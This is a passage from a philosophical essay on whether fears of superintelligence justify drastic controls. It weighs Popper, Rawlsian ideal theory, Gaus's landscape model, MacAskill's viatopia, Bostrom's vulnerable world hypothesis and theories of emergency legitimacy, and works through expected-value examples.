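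Researchers found what they call deterministic framing in the views of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI expects disaster unless governments build an "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen treats technology and free markets as the only way to achieve prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities take back control of research.

Three texts are a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their study as a snapshot. A larger problem is that the word "deterministic" doesn't fit MIRI or DAIR. Popper's historicist thinks that an event will happen whatever people do, while MIRI and DAIR both say that something bad will happen *unless* people act. Their warnings give people a reason to act, as does a doctor's warning that an infection will kill without treatment.

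The more damaging part of the finding is that each text presents its own remedy as the only one that could work. This claim needs separate evidence that milder measures would fail. Someone could accept MIRI's forecast and still think that licensing, or a higher limit on computing, would be enough.

Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same mentality in law. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for sorting systems into risk classes in advance, and President Biden's 2023 executive order for treating 10²⁶ operations as a sign of danger. A speed limit would also be deterministic by this standard, since it uses a number to mark danger before anyone has crashed. Their own proposal is close to piecemeal engineering. Governments would record the harm AI systems cause, compensate victims, try out rules on a small scale and revise them.

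AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how some people argue about them. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp make three complaints. The first, similar to one in O'Sullivan's essay, is that these arguments are deterministic.

Müller and Spielkamp also object to false precision. Some longtermists, who give priority to effects on the far future, count everyone who might ever live. By that count, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people now, including violations of their rights. But the 1 per cent comes from expert opinion rather than from data on how often such events occur. Müller and Spielkamp suspect that these calculations also favour dangers with short, easily modelled chains of causes. It is harder to model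 how human rights abuses could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any threat.

Their remaining complaint is that a plan based on survival takes a side, although it can appear neutral because almost everybody wants humanity to survive. Someone has to choose which dangers get attention and money, and Müller and Spielkamp think this choice pushes aside questions of justice and dignity. They would start with people's rights, for example by assessing how a system affects fundamental rights and by involving the people it affects.

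Popper would have agreed with much of this, since he too denied that adding future generations strengthens the case for making people suffer now. The objection to counting future people carries less weight against the treaty, because Scher and colleagues' comparison with nuclear plants works even if only living people are counted. The comparison does depend on the paper's figure of 10 per cent.

### A forecast that people can check

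People who take superintelligence seriously can answer that they are making a forecast, and that who gains from a forecast doesn't affect whether it is true. A company that sells flood barriers has an interest in predicting floods, but we would still check its prediction by measuring the river.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse offer such measurements in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Müller and Spielkamp quote. They estimate that the "effective cognitive labor" of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, through larger training runs, better algorithms and more computing for each answer. For life to go on as usual, they say, these trends would have to nearly stop. This claim is about trends, not laws of history, so Popper's second argument does not refute it. His argument does imply that forecasters should say which conditions keep the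 trends going and what would end them. If growth slowed sharply next year, the forecast would clearly need revising. The treaty's estimate that computing needs fall threefold a year can be tested in the same way.

Oldenburg and Papyshev partly accept this answer. They would treat catastrophic scenarios as hypotheses for people to test and debate, not as the main basis for policy. Müller and Spielkamp would object that a probability of extinction is still a personal judgement, however many trends support it. They are right, but governments often have to act on such judgements, such as how likely a neighbour is to invade.

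Measurements can confirm the forecast's claim that AI systems are becoming more capable, but they can't confirm in the same way that people would lose control of a system far more capable than any that exists, or that it would then kill everyone. The argument for drastic controls depends on these last two claims, which a person who accepts the first can reasonably doubt.

### A plan that names only a catastrophe

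Popper's objection about ultimate ends has less force against Scher and colleagues' treaty, because people can want to survive without sharing an ideal. They may still disagree about how much risk to accept for faster cures, and science cannot settle that either. The objection would apply in full if world leaders added social goals, such as ending unemployment, to the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

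But Popper's preference for fighting evils does not straightforwardly favour the treaty. He expected people to agree about evils because evils are "with us here and now", but nobody has experienced extinction by AI. The disagreement is therefore largely about what will happen, so evidence can narrow it, even though evidence could never settle a dispute between rival ideals.

Popper's point about who makes the sacrifice depends on how near the danger is. If superintelligence could arrive within twenty years, a researcher banned from publishing her algorithm is one of the people the ban might save. If it is a century away, or if the case for the ban rests on protecting people not yet born, she is giving up her work for the benefit of others, as in the plans Popper condemned.

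The need to hold one course for decades applies to the treaty almost unchanged. Citizens could criticise the treaty freely without breaking it, since it does not require anyone to share a vision of society. But its supporters believe that one large country could undo the effort by leaving, so they would have a strong reason to see an opposition party that promised to leave as a danger to humanity, and to treat it as one.

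Tracing mistakes would be difficult too, even though the treaty covers only one technology. If no superintelligence appeared, officials could credit the controls, and critics could reply that there had never been any danger. Because the treaty is meant to bind every country, there would be no country without the controls for comparison. Stopping large experiments would also remove some of the evidence that could show whether the limits were too strict or too loose.

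Popper accepted the use of force against a real threat. In the same Brussels talk, he supported an international police force to stop wars of aggression and the ill-treatment of minorities. He feared planners whom nobody could correct, and a council of two governments that can block inspections of their own territory is harder to correct than a police force answerable to a court.

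## Does knowing the destination help in choosing the next step?

Popper feared what planners would do to people for the sake of an ideal society. Rawls thought that reformers still need an ideal. *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (Berg, 2019) explains that Rawls wanted it to show reformers which injustices are most urgent and how the parts of a just society depend on one another, so that they could then work out the steps toward that society.

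Sen thought that people can compare two options without a picture of a perfectly just society. He wrote that they care about preventing famine, and much less about whether perfect justice requires a top tax rate of 45 or 46 per cent.

Jones (2022), in *Ideal Theory as Faith*, agrees that grave injustices come first but thinks Sen goes too far. A medical student who wants to become a doctor for the poor would help more people this year by leaving her course and working full-time at a homeless shelter. If she compared only this year's options, she would choose the shelter, but she stays because she knows where the course leads. Jones thinks a true picture of a just society would likewise show reformers which attractive steps lead away from it.

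The student, however, has seen thousands of people finish medical school, while nobody has seen a fully just society. Jones accepts this and argues that anyone who defends an ideal must show that its principles would still be right in the society it describes, which requires knowing roughly what that society will be like. Studies of forecasting give no reason for confidence in long-range predictions of this kind, because societies are complex and rare events can transform them. Jones concludes that belief in an ideal society rests on faith, as religious belief does. This faith can give people hope when reform is going badly, but they cannot reasonably demand that everyone else pursue that ideal.

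### The problem of second best

Suppose a chemical company has a monopoly and pollutes a river. In an ideal economy the company would have competitors, and polluters would pay for the damage they do. If the government has no way to charge for pollution, breaking up the monopoly may make matters worse, because rival firms will cut prices, sell more and pollute more. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster argued more generally in 1956 that when one condition of the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the other conditions can do harm.

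In Berg's example, she wants pasta with tomato sauce and Parmesan but has no pasta. Of the meals she could still make, a bowl of sauce with cheese is the most similar, but she would much rather have a burrito with rice and beans. Critics of ideal theory conclude that when an ideal is unavailable, similarity to it is a poor guide to what to do.

Berg thinks the problem is at least as bad for reformers who have no ideal. They compare two situations at a time, and a feature that looks bad in a single comparison may be useful later. For example, some scientists have considered scattering iron filings in the ocean to feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. Anybody choosing between two otherwise similar worlds would pick the one without iron in its oceans. But someone who asks how to limit climate change might find that the iron is necessary. Berg doesn't recommend adding iron, but says nobody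 can settle the question without looking ahead.

Her example supports having a goal, but the goal need not be a picture of a perfect society. People can want to limit warming and disagree about almost everything else. Berg grants this, but warns that people who reach a limited goal may get stuck there. She also accepts Sen's point that people won't agree on a complete ideal soon. She borrows her solution from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that judges often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the theory behind the decision. Citizens could similarly agree on some concrete features of a better society. For example, a libertarian and a socialist might have different reasons for wanting courts that anyone can afford to use.

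### A rugged landscape

Gerald Gaus built a formal model of the problem in his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) and restated it in a later reply to his critics. He pictures every possible society as a point on a landscape. The height of a point represents how just that society would be, and the distance between two points represents how much their institutions differ. A society can therefore have institutions close to the ideal and still be unjust.

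The shape of the landscape depends on how much institutions affect one another. Gaus took this part of the model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who used it to study genes. A society has *N* institutions, and the value of each depends on *K* of the others. If *K* is zero, each institution adds its own share of justice regardless of the others. The landscape is then one smooth mountain, usually compared to Mount Fuji, and anyone who keeps making improvements will reach the top.

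As *K* rises, the landscape gains more peaks. Ten institutions that can each take one of two forms make 1,024 possible societies, and each society has ten neighbours that differ from it in one institution. If every institution affects every other, a society's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores, so the society has a one in eleven chance of scoring higher than all ten. That gives about 93 peaks, only one of which is the highest. Reformers who accept only improvements will stop at whichever peak they reach first.

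Gaus uses the example of a country that can run each of four areas of life through a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote to illustrate the difficulty. Its socialist citizens score their current society at 50 out of 100.

| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Local reform | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
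| Step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

A vote on public goods is part of the ideal, but introducing it alone lowers the score, because the rich can dominate the vote while markets still set incomes. Letting officials set incomes raises the score by sharing money more fairly, but it also gives power to experts, and these socialists want people to govern themselves. So the citizens must choose between a fairly sure improvement nearby and a step towards an ideal they may never reach. Gaus calls this "The Choice", and argues that it is almost certain to arise somewhere once a society has many institutions that affect one another.

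Gaus thinks people can see only their own neighbourhood of the landscape, so they can't tell whether the peak is worth the descent. They know roughly what would happen if a vote replaced one bureaucracy, because they have seen both at work, but nobody knows what life would be like with three of the four areas rearranged. Gaus also expects that people who got halfway to the ideal would have learned so much that they would change their minds about it.

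Gaus's example is less of a dilemma than it looks. Today's society and the society with the local reform each differ from the ideal in three areas. The reform counts as a step away only because these socialists think rule by experts is less like self-government than a market is. After the reform, citizens could put public goods to a vote, which is also where the other route leads next, and they would never have to pass through 40. Gaus points this out himself. Someone who judged likeness differently would see an easy path where the socialists see a dilemma, and he takes this as a reason for people with different ideals to live together and argue. In the "Open Society" he recommends, many groups pursue their own ideas of justice under shared rules, and no group may impose its ideas on the rest.

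Gaus allows for long shots. He says a manufacturer might assign most of its engineers to improving the current product and a few to trying something radically new, since otherwise it may end up with the best possible Betamax recorder. But the manufacturer keeps selling the old product during the experiment, while a government that tries out a new society on its whole population has to give up the old one.

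### What the odds would have to be

Suppose a government can either pass a reform worth 10 that has a 90 per cent chance of working, or pursue an ideal worth 100 and lose 30 in income and freedom whether or not the country ever reaches it. The numbers are invented, and the units are whatever the government is trying to increase.

The expected value of the reform is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If *p* is the chance of reaching the ideal, the expected value of the attempt is 100*p* − 30. The ideal is the better bet only if

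100*p* − 30 > 9, which means *p* > 0.39.

The government therefore needs a better than 39 per cent chance of success to justify forgoing the reform. That figure assumes that it can do only one of the two and that a failed attempt loses exactly 30. The required chance changes a lot if either assumption changes.

| Situation | The attempt is worth making if | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The government must choose one | 100*p* − 30 > 9 | 39% |
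| It can do both | 100*p* − 30 > 0 | 30% |
| It must choose one, but learns after spending 10 whether the attempt will work, and can stop | 70*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 9 | 24% |
| It must choose one, and a failed attempt costs 150 because nobody can undo it | 70*p* − 150(1 − *p*) > 9 | 72% |

In the last two rows, success brings 70, which is 100 minus the full cost of 30. The ideal and the cost of reaching it are the same in both, but the chance of success needed to justify the attempt is three times as high when the country cannot turn back. A planner can therefore strengthen the case for an ambitious attempt by making it easier to abandon, even if the odds of success stay the same.

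The reform can also be the irreversible step. Say the chance of reaching the ideal is 35 per cent. The attempt is then worth 5 and the reform 9, so the government should prefer the reform. Suppose, though, that in ten years researchers will know whether the ideal is reachable, and that nothing is lost by waiting. The government could wait and attempt the ideal only if it is reachable, which is worth 0.35 × 70 = 24.5. If the reform keeps that option open, the government should pass it and wait, for a total of 33.5. If the reform removes the option, the government would give up 24.5 to gain 9. Some knowledge of the destination therefore helps in choosing the next step here, even though the government should not attempt the ideal yet.

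But the calculation needs a value for *p*, and Gaus denies that anyone has one for a distant society. He uses the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people cannot assign useful probabilities at all. If *p* could lie anywhere between 10 and 70 per cent, the attempt is worth anything from −20 to 40, and comparing that range with 9 doesn't show which option is better. A planner who announces a chance of 40 per cent in such a case has decided the result by choosing the number. The calculation also leaves out who bears the 30 and who enjoys the 100, which was one of Popper's complaints.

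### Can reformers avoid the choice?

Several philosophers think reformers rarely have to choose between improving things locally and approaching the ideal. In *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, Neufeld and Watson, two followers of Rawls, complain that Gaus gives hardly any real cases, and that most of those are communist movements. They list reforms that Americans who share Rawls's outlook might support, such as public money for election campaigns, universal health care and limits on inheritance. Each would remedy a present injustice, and each also seems to bring the country closer to what Rawls called a property-owning democracy, in which most people start life with some wealth and a good education. If so, citizens can make local improvements and approach the ideal at the same time.

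Neufeld and Watson also think that ideals can grow out of ordinary reform. Citizens who back five reforms have to ask whether the five would undermine one another, and in doing so they already picture the society that all five would produce. Gaus replies that coexistence is not enough, because some institutions that can coexist still interact badly. Both points are reasonable, and their disagreement is an empirical one about particular reforms. Neufeld and Watson admit that they may be wrong about their reforms, and Gaus does not show that any of these would lead away from Rawls's ideal.

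Even on a smooth mountain, they add, people may want to know what is at the top. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, and a follower of Rawls, who wants fair terms for each person, could support the same reforms for some years, until a step up one mountain became a step down the other. A rough picture of both summits might help an undecided citizen choose between them.

Other critics attack the model itself. Stone (2020), in *Ideal Theory*, argues that no contemporary theory of justice has the form that Gaus describes, with one scale for justice and another for distance from the ideal. Wiens, in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, argues that the model has many of the same limits as the navigation metaphor it came from. Gaus answers that "peak" and "height" have exact definitions in his model, just as "player" and "strategy" do in game theory. This defends his mathematics but doesn't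 show that real societies are rugged. For that he relies on Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found through long fieldwork on institutions that changing one rule can alter the effect of the others. Their work makes it likely that *K* is above zero, but how far above, and therefore how often reformers face The Choice, is unknown.

David Estlund of Brown University avoids the problem differently, by denying that a theory of justice has to guide anyone. *Gaus on Ideal Justice* (Räikkä, 2017) quotes him as saying that it is a mistake to expect principles of justice to identify suitable practical goals. People may never be fully just, as they may never be fully honest, but the standard could still be correct. If Estlund is right, Gaus's argument about reform does not count against the ideal. But then a government could not cite that ideal as its reason for restricting anybody, because such a standard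 does not tell people which way to move.

Räikkä holds that people can often fight an evil and soften its effects at the same time. In his example, a school principal sets up one committee to end bullying and another to deal with the cases that will happen in the meantime. Both committees fail because the principal has money for only a few meetings, and more money would have solved the problem.

Räikkä also gives a harder case, in which members of a religious sect treat their children badly. One organisation campaigns to make this a crime, while a second tries to persuade the sect to be less harsh and helps the children who have suffered. The second organisation has some success, the newspapers report it, and the public loses interest in a new law, so a modest gain prevents a larger one. Räikkä thinks the two organisations should have coordinated their work. This is good advice, but it would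 not always have been enough. If the public cares only while the abuse is at its worst, any improvement will reduce support for the campaign, however well the organisations cooperate. Räikkä leaves open whether people can pursue large social ideals and local gains together.

People who want a worldwide halt to the training of powerful AI and people who want governments to license it are in a similar position. A licensing law might weaken support for a halt by reassuring voters, but it might also produce the inspectors and records a halt would need. The early stages of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted largely avoid this problem because they are useful with or without a halt. The Choice arises later, when governments must decide whether to ban research that already does people some good.

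### A waystation instead of a destination

In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill proposes that people aim for a *viatopia*, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He contrasts this with aiming for an ideal society or simply for the next reform. He compares it to the approach of a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do in life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. He also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum as *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*.

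A footnote defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90, and otherwise a future worth nothing, scores 54 and qualifies. If it also had a 10 per cent chance of a future worth −100, its score would fall to 44 and it would not qualify. The definition is precise, but no real government could calculate the score.

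MacAskill rejects utopianism because its record is poor. People in every generation have been sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants have found those societies repellent. He sees no reason to think people today would do better.

He has more sympathy for piecemeal engineering, but thinks it will fail during a transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together. He argues that someone who simply solves the most urgent problem has no way to decide whether governments should speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for security and cooperation. Such a person may take quick gains at the expense of the long run. This is a little unfair to Popper, whose rule for setting priorities was to attack the worst suffering first. But that rule doesn't help in weighing a disease that is killing people now against a danger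 that has not yet hurt anyone.

MacAskill describes a viatopia by adapting Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which people want whatever their other goals. A society might likewise want wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever future its members prefer. It should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that people come to accept the better arguments over time. He calls the list provisional.

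Simon, a commenter on the forum, asked when this would lead to different decisions from piecemeal reform, since reformers already want wealth and safety. The essay gives no example, so suppose a company offers to run every hospital in a country with its AI and halve cancer deaths, in return for a contract that no later government can cancel. A reformer who looks only at cancer will sign. Someone who wants to keep options open will refuse, or demand the right to cancel, for the same reason the government in the worked example should refuse a reform that closes the road. Popper would probably refuse too, because he wanted voters to be able to correct every reform. The difference between MacAskill and a careful piecemeal engineer is therefore smaller than the essay suggests.

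David Mathers raised a more basic doubt in the same discussion. He asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's answer lies in his comparisons to the teenager and to travellers lost in the wilderness who climb to higher ground to see where they are. Climbing a hill lets travellers see further, but in Gaus's model people understand a society well when it is close to their own, however advanced their own is. MacAskill would have to show that richer and more thoughtful societies are better at judging distant futures. This is at least plausible, since education and open debate have helped people notice past mistakes. But a society with superintelligent machines would be so unlike any existing one that even the waystation lies well outside the neighbourhood people know.

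Tristan Katz, another commenter, objected to offering a positive vision at all. Katz argued that if the transition is as dangerous as MacAskill believes, the priority is to delay it until people can make it safe, and an attractive picture of what comes afterwards may mislead readers. Delaying the transition and offering a positive vision are compatible in principle, because MacAskill's own list includes a low risk of catastrophe. But he does not say in the essay how much delay that goal would justify.

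### The long reflection, and who ends it

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted one version of viatopia, the *long reflection*. Humanity would first make itself safe from disaster. People would then think and argue about what a good life is, and work out what the most flourishing society would be, before committing to anything permanent. MacAskill now thinks the reflection need not be long, since superintelligent AI could do a great deal of thinking in a short time. He also mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities try out different ideals, anyone may leave a community, and no community may impose its ideal on another.

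The last item on MacAskill's list is enough stability that the structures of a viatopia "cannot be easily overturned". Without that stability, any general could interrupt the reflection, and it would not protect anyone's options. But the same requirement raises much of what worried Popper. MacAskill offers no blueprint and his essay proposes no restrictions, but he does want people to make decisions now that move society towards viatopia. Once somebody specifies viatopia in enough detail to settle whether AI should speed up or slow down, governments will be deriving present measures from a design for future institutions. Because viatopia is a waystation, people need not agree on an ultimate ideal, but they still have to hold one course until they reach viatopia and then protect it.

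Keeping options open also requires stopping people from closing them. Some citizens may want a future without superintelligence, and others a future that superintelligent machines largely run. A government that wants to preserve both possibilities must prevent anyone from building such a machine while the discussion goes on. For those who want to build one now, this is a ban, and enforcing it takes inspectors with real powers.

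It matters which structures become hard to overturn. Many constitutions make it difficult to abolish elections or free speech, and this stability leaves later generations freer to change everything else. Protecting an office that judges which arguments are better, or whether humanity has reflected enough, would have a very different effect. The forum commenter Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are good, and thought that settling the matter in a way everyone accepted would take a breakthrough in philosophy. Until then, an official who had to decide would have to rely on his own judgement. Unless courts or voters could overrule him, he would dominate, in Pettit's sense, everyone waiting for his decision.

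MacAskill has a partial defence, because by "outcome" he means the whole history of a society, including how it got there. People who object to dictatorship can therefore deny that a future is nearly best if a dictator seized power to bring it about. This helps them judge a history afterwards, but it does not restrain an official in the middle of one. Mathers noticed that the list of conditions contains nothing about the concentration of power or wealth. It also has no condition for leaving a waystation, and the test in the footnote cannot serve as one because it depends on the probabilities of an ideal observer. Citizens could vote to leave a waystation whenever they liked if its only fixed features were elections, independent courts and open debate. But if a worldwide ban on research were also fixed, somebody would need the authority to lift it, and the essay does not specify who.

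## Can the risk of catastrophe justify control before any harm has happened?

A government that wants only to prevent extinction does not have to describe a waystation like MacAskill's, but it must explain why it should act before anyone is hurt. Most safety rules follow accidents. When an aircraft crashes, investigators work out why, and regulators change the rules. After human extinction there would be nobody left to change the rules, so a control introduced only after the first harm would come too late.

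### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to technology in general. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (causing some harm). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball by luck.

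Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the people it forced out would have guessed the reason. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people for owning the wrong materials once bombs had gone off in a few cities.

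The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The condition has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to stop practically every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
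- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a smaller disaster would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

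A black ball could let one person destroy a city, or give two rival states a strong reason to strike first. It could also let millions of people each make a small profit from something that ruins the climate when they all do it. Even careful people could cause a disaster by accident, which is why physicists in the 1940s had to calculate whether a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air. Bostrom groups a race to build superintelligence with the case of the rival states, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

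Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds that none would work in general. Governments could slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This gains time but is not a lasting answer if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would do little if a single attacker is enough. Halving that number would still leave far too many, and he guesses that it would lower the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent.

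### Surveillance in advance

Bostrom concludes that only two changes would protect civilisation against most black balls. States would need to be able to intercept almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and some global authority would need to be able to make states cooperate.

To illustrate the first change, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and sends suspicious ones to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world output. The second change is necessary because if a single state refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, one of them could start a pandemic that killed billions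 elsewhere.

Bostrom's strongest argument is that governments would have to build a surveillance system before they knew what threat it was for, because waiting until a black ball appeared would leave too little time. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a blogger could work out within days how to turn a newly published biology paper into a weapon. Bostrom suggests that governments might build the system and leave most of it switched off.

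Bostrom admits that even a surveillance system on standby is dangerous, because it would be "turnkey totalitarianism" for whoever took it over. He hopes engineers could design it so that several independent parties had to agree before anyone could use it. On Pettit's account, that requirement would matter more than whether the system was on, because an unchecked agency would dominate the people it could watch even while the cameras were off.

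Bostrom's conclusions are more cautious than his examples. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He writes that the hypothesis is a reason for surveillance and global governance "roughly proportional" in strength to the probability that it is true, and that other considerations might outweigh it. Those he lists include despots who could no longer be overthrown and a world government that, once captured by a bad ideology, might never allow an alternative. He says it may be prudent to start with partial measures, such as requiring background checks in certain laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

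The probability of the hypothesis also doesn't settle when to act, because the black ball is predicted only "at some point". Someone who accepts the hypothesis could expect the ball in five years or in five hundred. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. A forecast about a particular technology, like the one behind the MIRI treaty, at least gives people a nearer event to debate, and it calls for watching chips and researchers instead of everybody.

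The hypothesis does not establish who should hold the power, so the legitimacy of whoever holds it needs a separate argument. Bostrom notes that, under the hypothesis, one superpower would be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency.

### Weighing extinction against autocracy

A government that builds strong controls to prevent one permanent disaster may make another more likely. In a hypothetical case, a control lowers the chance of extinction from 10 to 6 per cent but raises the chance of a lasting autocracy by 6 percentage points.

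Count extinction as a loss of 1 and lasting autocracy as a loss of *a*. The control avoids an expected loss of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 and adds an expected loss of 0.06*a*. It is the better choice only if

0.06*a* < 0.04, which means *a* < ⅔.

Someone who thinks lasting autocracy is half as bad as extinction should therefore accept the control, and someone who thinks it is three-quarters as bad should reject it, even if they agree on every probability. The cut-off is also very sensitive to the probabilities.

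| Situation | The control is better if lasting autocracy is |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk falls from 10% to 6%, autocracy risk rises by 6 points | less than ⅔ as bad as extinction |
| The same, but safeguards limit the rise to 3 points | less than 1⅓ times as bad |
| The same as the first row, but the control also prevents 2 points of autocracy risk from AI itself | less bad than extinction |
| Extinction risk falls only from 1% to 0.6%, autocracy risk rises by 6 points | less than 1/15 as bad |

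The third row reflects Scher and colleagues' fear that superintelligence would leave a few people in charge. Bostrom similarly suggests that a careful surveillance system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

How bad a lasting autocracy would be depends largely on its duration. Most people alive today would survive it, so anyone who counts only them might put *a* well below two-thirds. But Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, count universal oppression from which humanity could never recover as an existential catastrophe. On that view, *a* might be close to 1, and counting more future generations doesn't strengthen the case for control, since both disasters would ruin those generations' prospects. If the autocracy would collapse after a century, however, counting more future generations makes it less bad relative to extinction.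 People who care most about the distant future therefore have a special reason to worry about controls that nobody could ever remove.

The expected-value calculation leaves out rights. Bostrom predicts that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities with easily made bombs, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If each plotter could kill a million people, the calculation overwhelmingly supports this. Someone who believes that the state may never knowingly imprison the innocent can accept all the numbers and still reject the policy. The calculation also doesn't show where the 10 per cent came from, or what to do if half the experts think it should be 1 per cent.

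### Can safety come before democracy?

Even a control that passes the calculation could come from people with no right to impose it. Mittiga (2021) argues in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* that in an emergency, the right to rule can depend on putting safety before democratic procedure.

Mittiga divides legitimacy into two levels. *Foundational legitimacy* requires a government to keep its citizens safe, for instance by securing food and water and preventing avoidable disasters. *Contingent legitimacy* requires it to use power in ways that citizens can accept. What they can accept has changed over time. Kings once claimed the right to rule by descent, while most people today expect elections and individual rights. Governments can normally meet both requirements together. When they can't, he thinks safety must come first, because people need to be alive and reasonably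 secure before they can have a democracy.

Mittiga points out that democracies already act this way. Abraham Lincoln suspended important constitutional rights during the American Civil War, and many governments delayed elections and restricted movement during the Covid-19 pandemic. He believes climate change is, or may soon be, serious enough for the same reasoning to apply. If nothing else would work, a government might limit how much meat people eat, censor climate denial, or keep people with significant ties to polluting industries out of public office. It might also create a body that could overturn a referendum rejecting a carbon tax.

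Mittiga offers this as a warning and does not endorse authoritarian rule. He says people who dislike these measures should act early so that no government ever needs them. He also suggests that emergency powers should be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis requires. In 2019 the Chilean government responded to protests over a rise in metro fares with martial law and curfews. Mittiga considers this illegitimate because the government was itself the main source of danger and had peaceful ways to calm the protests.

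Mittiga's account extends to dangers that have not yet appeared, because a government that protects people today but could not handle a future emergency may already lack foundational legitimacy. On this view, officials who ignored a credible warning about superintelligence would be failing at their most basic task. But the account also requires the danger to be credible and the emergency power to be necessary, and both are disputed for AI. Mittiga shows what would follow if democracy stood in the way of survival, without establishing that it does. Even for climate change, he leaves open whether authoritarian governments do better, and he cites some evidence that more deliberative democracies do.

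Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, raise a more basic objection. Most theorists accept that a government can lose its legitimacy by acting very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. A neighbour who would manage your money better than you do has no right to take over your bank account. Barrett and Schmidt add that a government in a permanent state of emergency should alarm even people who care most about the far future, since it could abuse its powers or permanently entrench the wrong values. Mittiga also sees part of this problem, observing that the United States has been in a continuous state of emergency over terrorism since 2001, and terrorism is a threat that had already caused harm.

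### When success leaves nothing to see

When governments closed schools in 2020, people were already dying of Covid-19. In *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, a paper from a Stanford conference on existential risk, Slate (2023) observes that nearly all theories of emergency government assume a danger like this, one that is present or about to arrive. In these theories, officials may break the normal rules to stop the danger, and their actions become legitimate when people later approve of them.

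A government that acts on a forecast cannot count on that approval. If its measures succeed, the disaster never happens, so nobody sees the emergency that was supposed to justify them. Slate calls this a paradox because the government's success removes what would have made it legitimate.

A calculation shows how little people would learn from looking back. Suppose a citizen thinks it equally likely that there is no danger at all, or that the danger is real and the control has cut the risk of extinction over some period from 10 to 6 per cent. The period passes quietly. If there was no danger, a quiet period was certain, and if the danger was real, it still had a 94 per cent chance of happening. The citizen's confidence that the danger was real should therefore fall from 50 per cent to

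0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 1) ≈ 48.5 per cent.

Supporters and opponents of the control could go on disagreeing for decades, as they could over the treaty.

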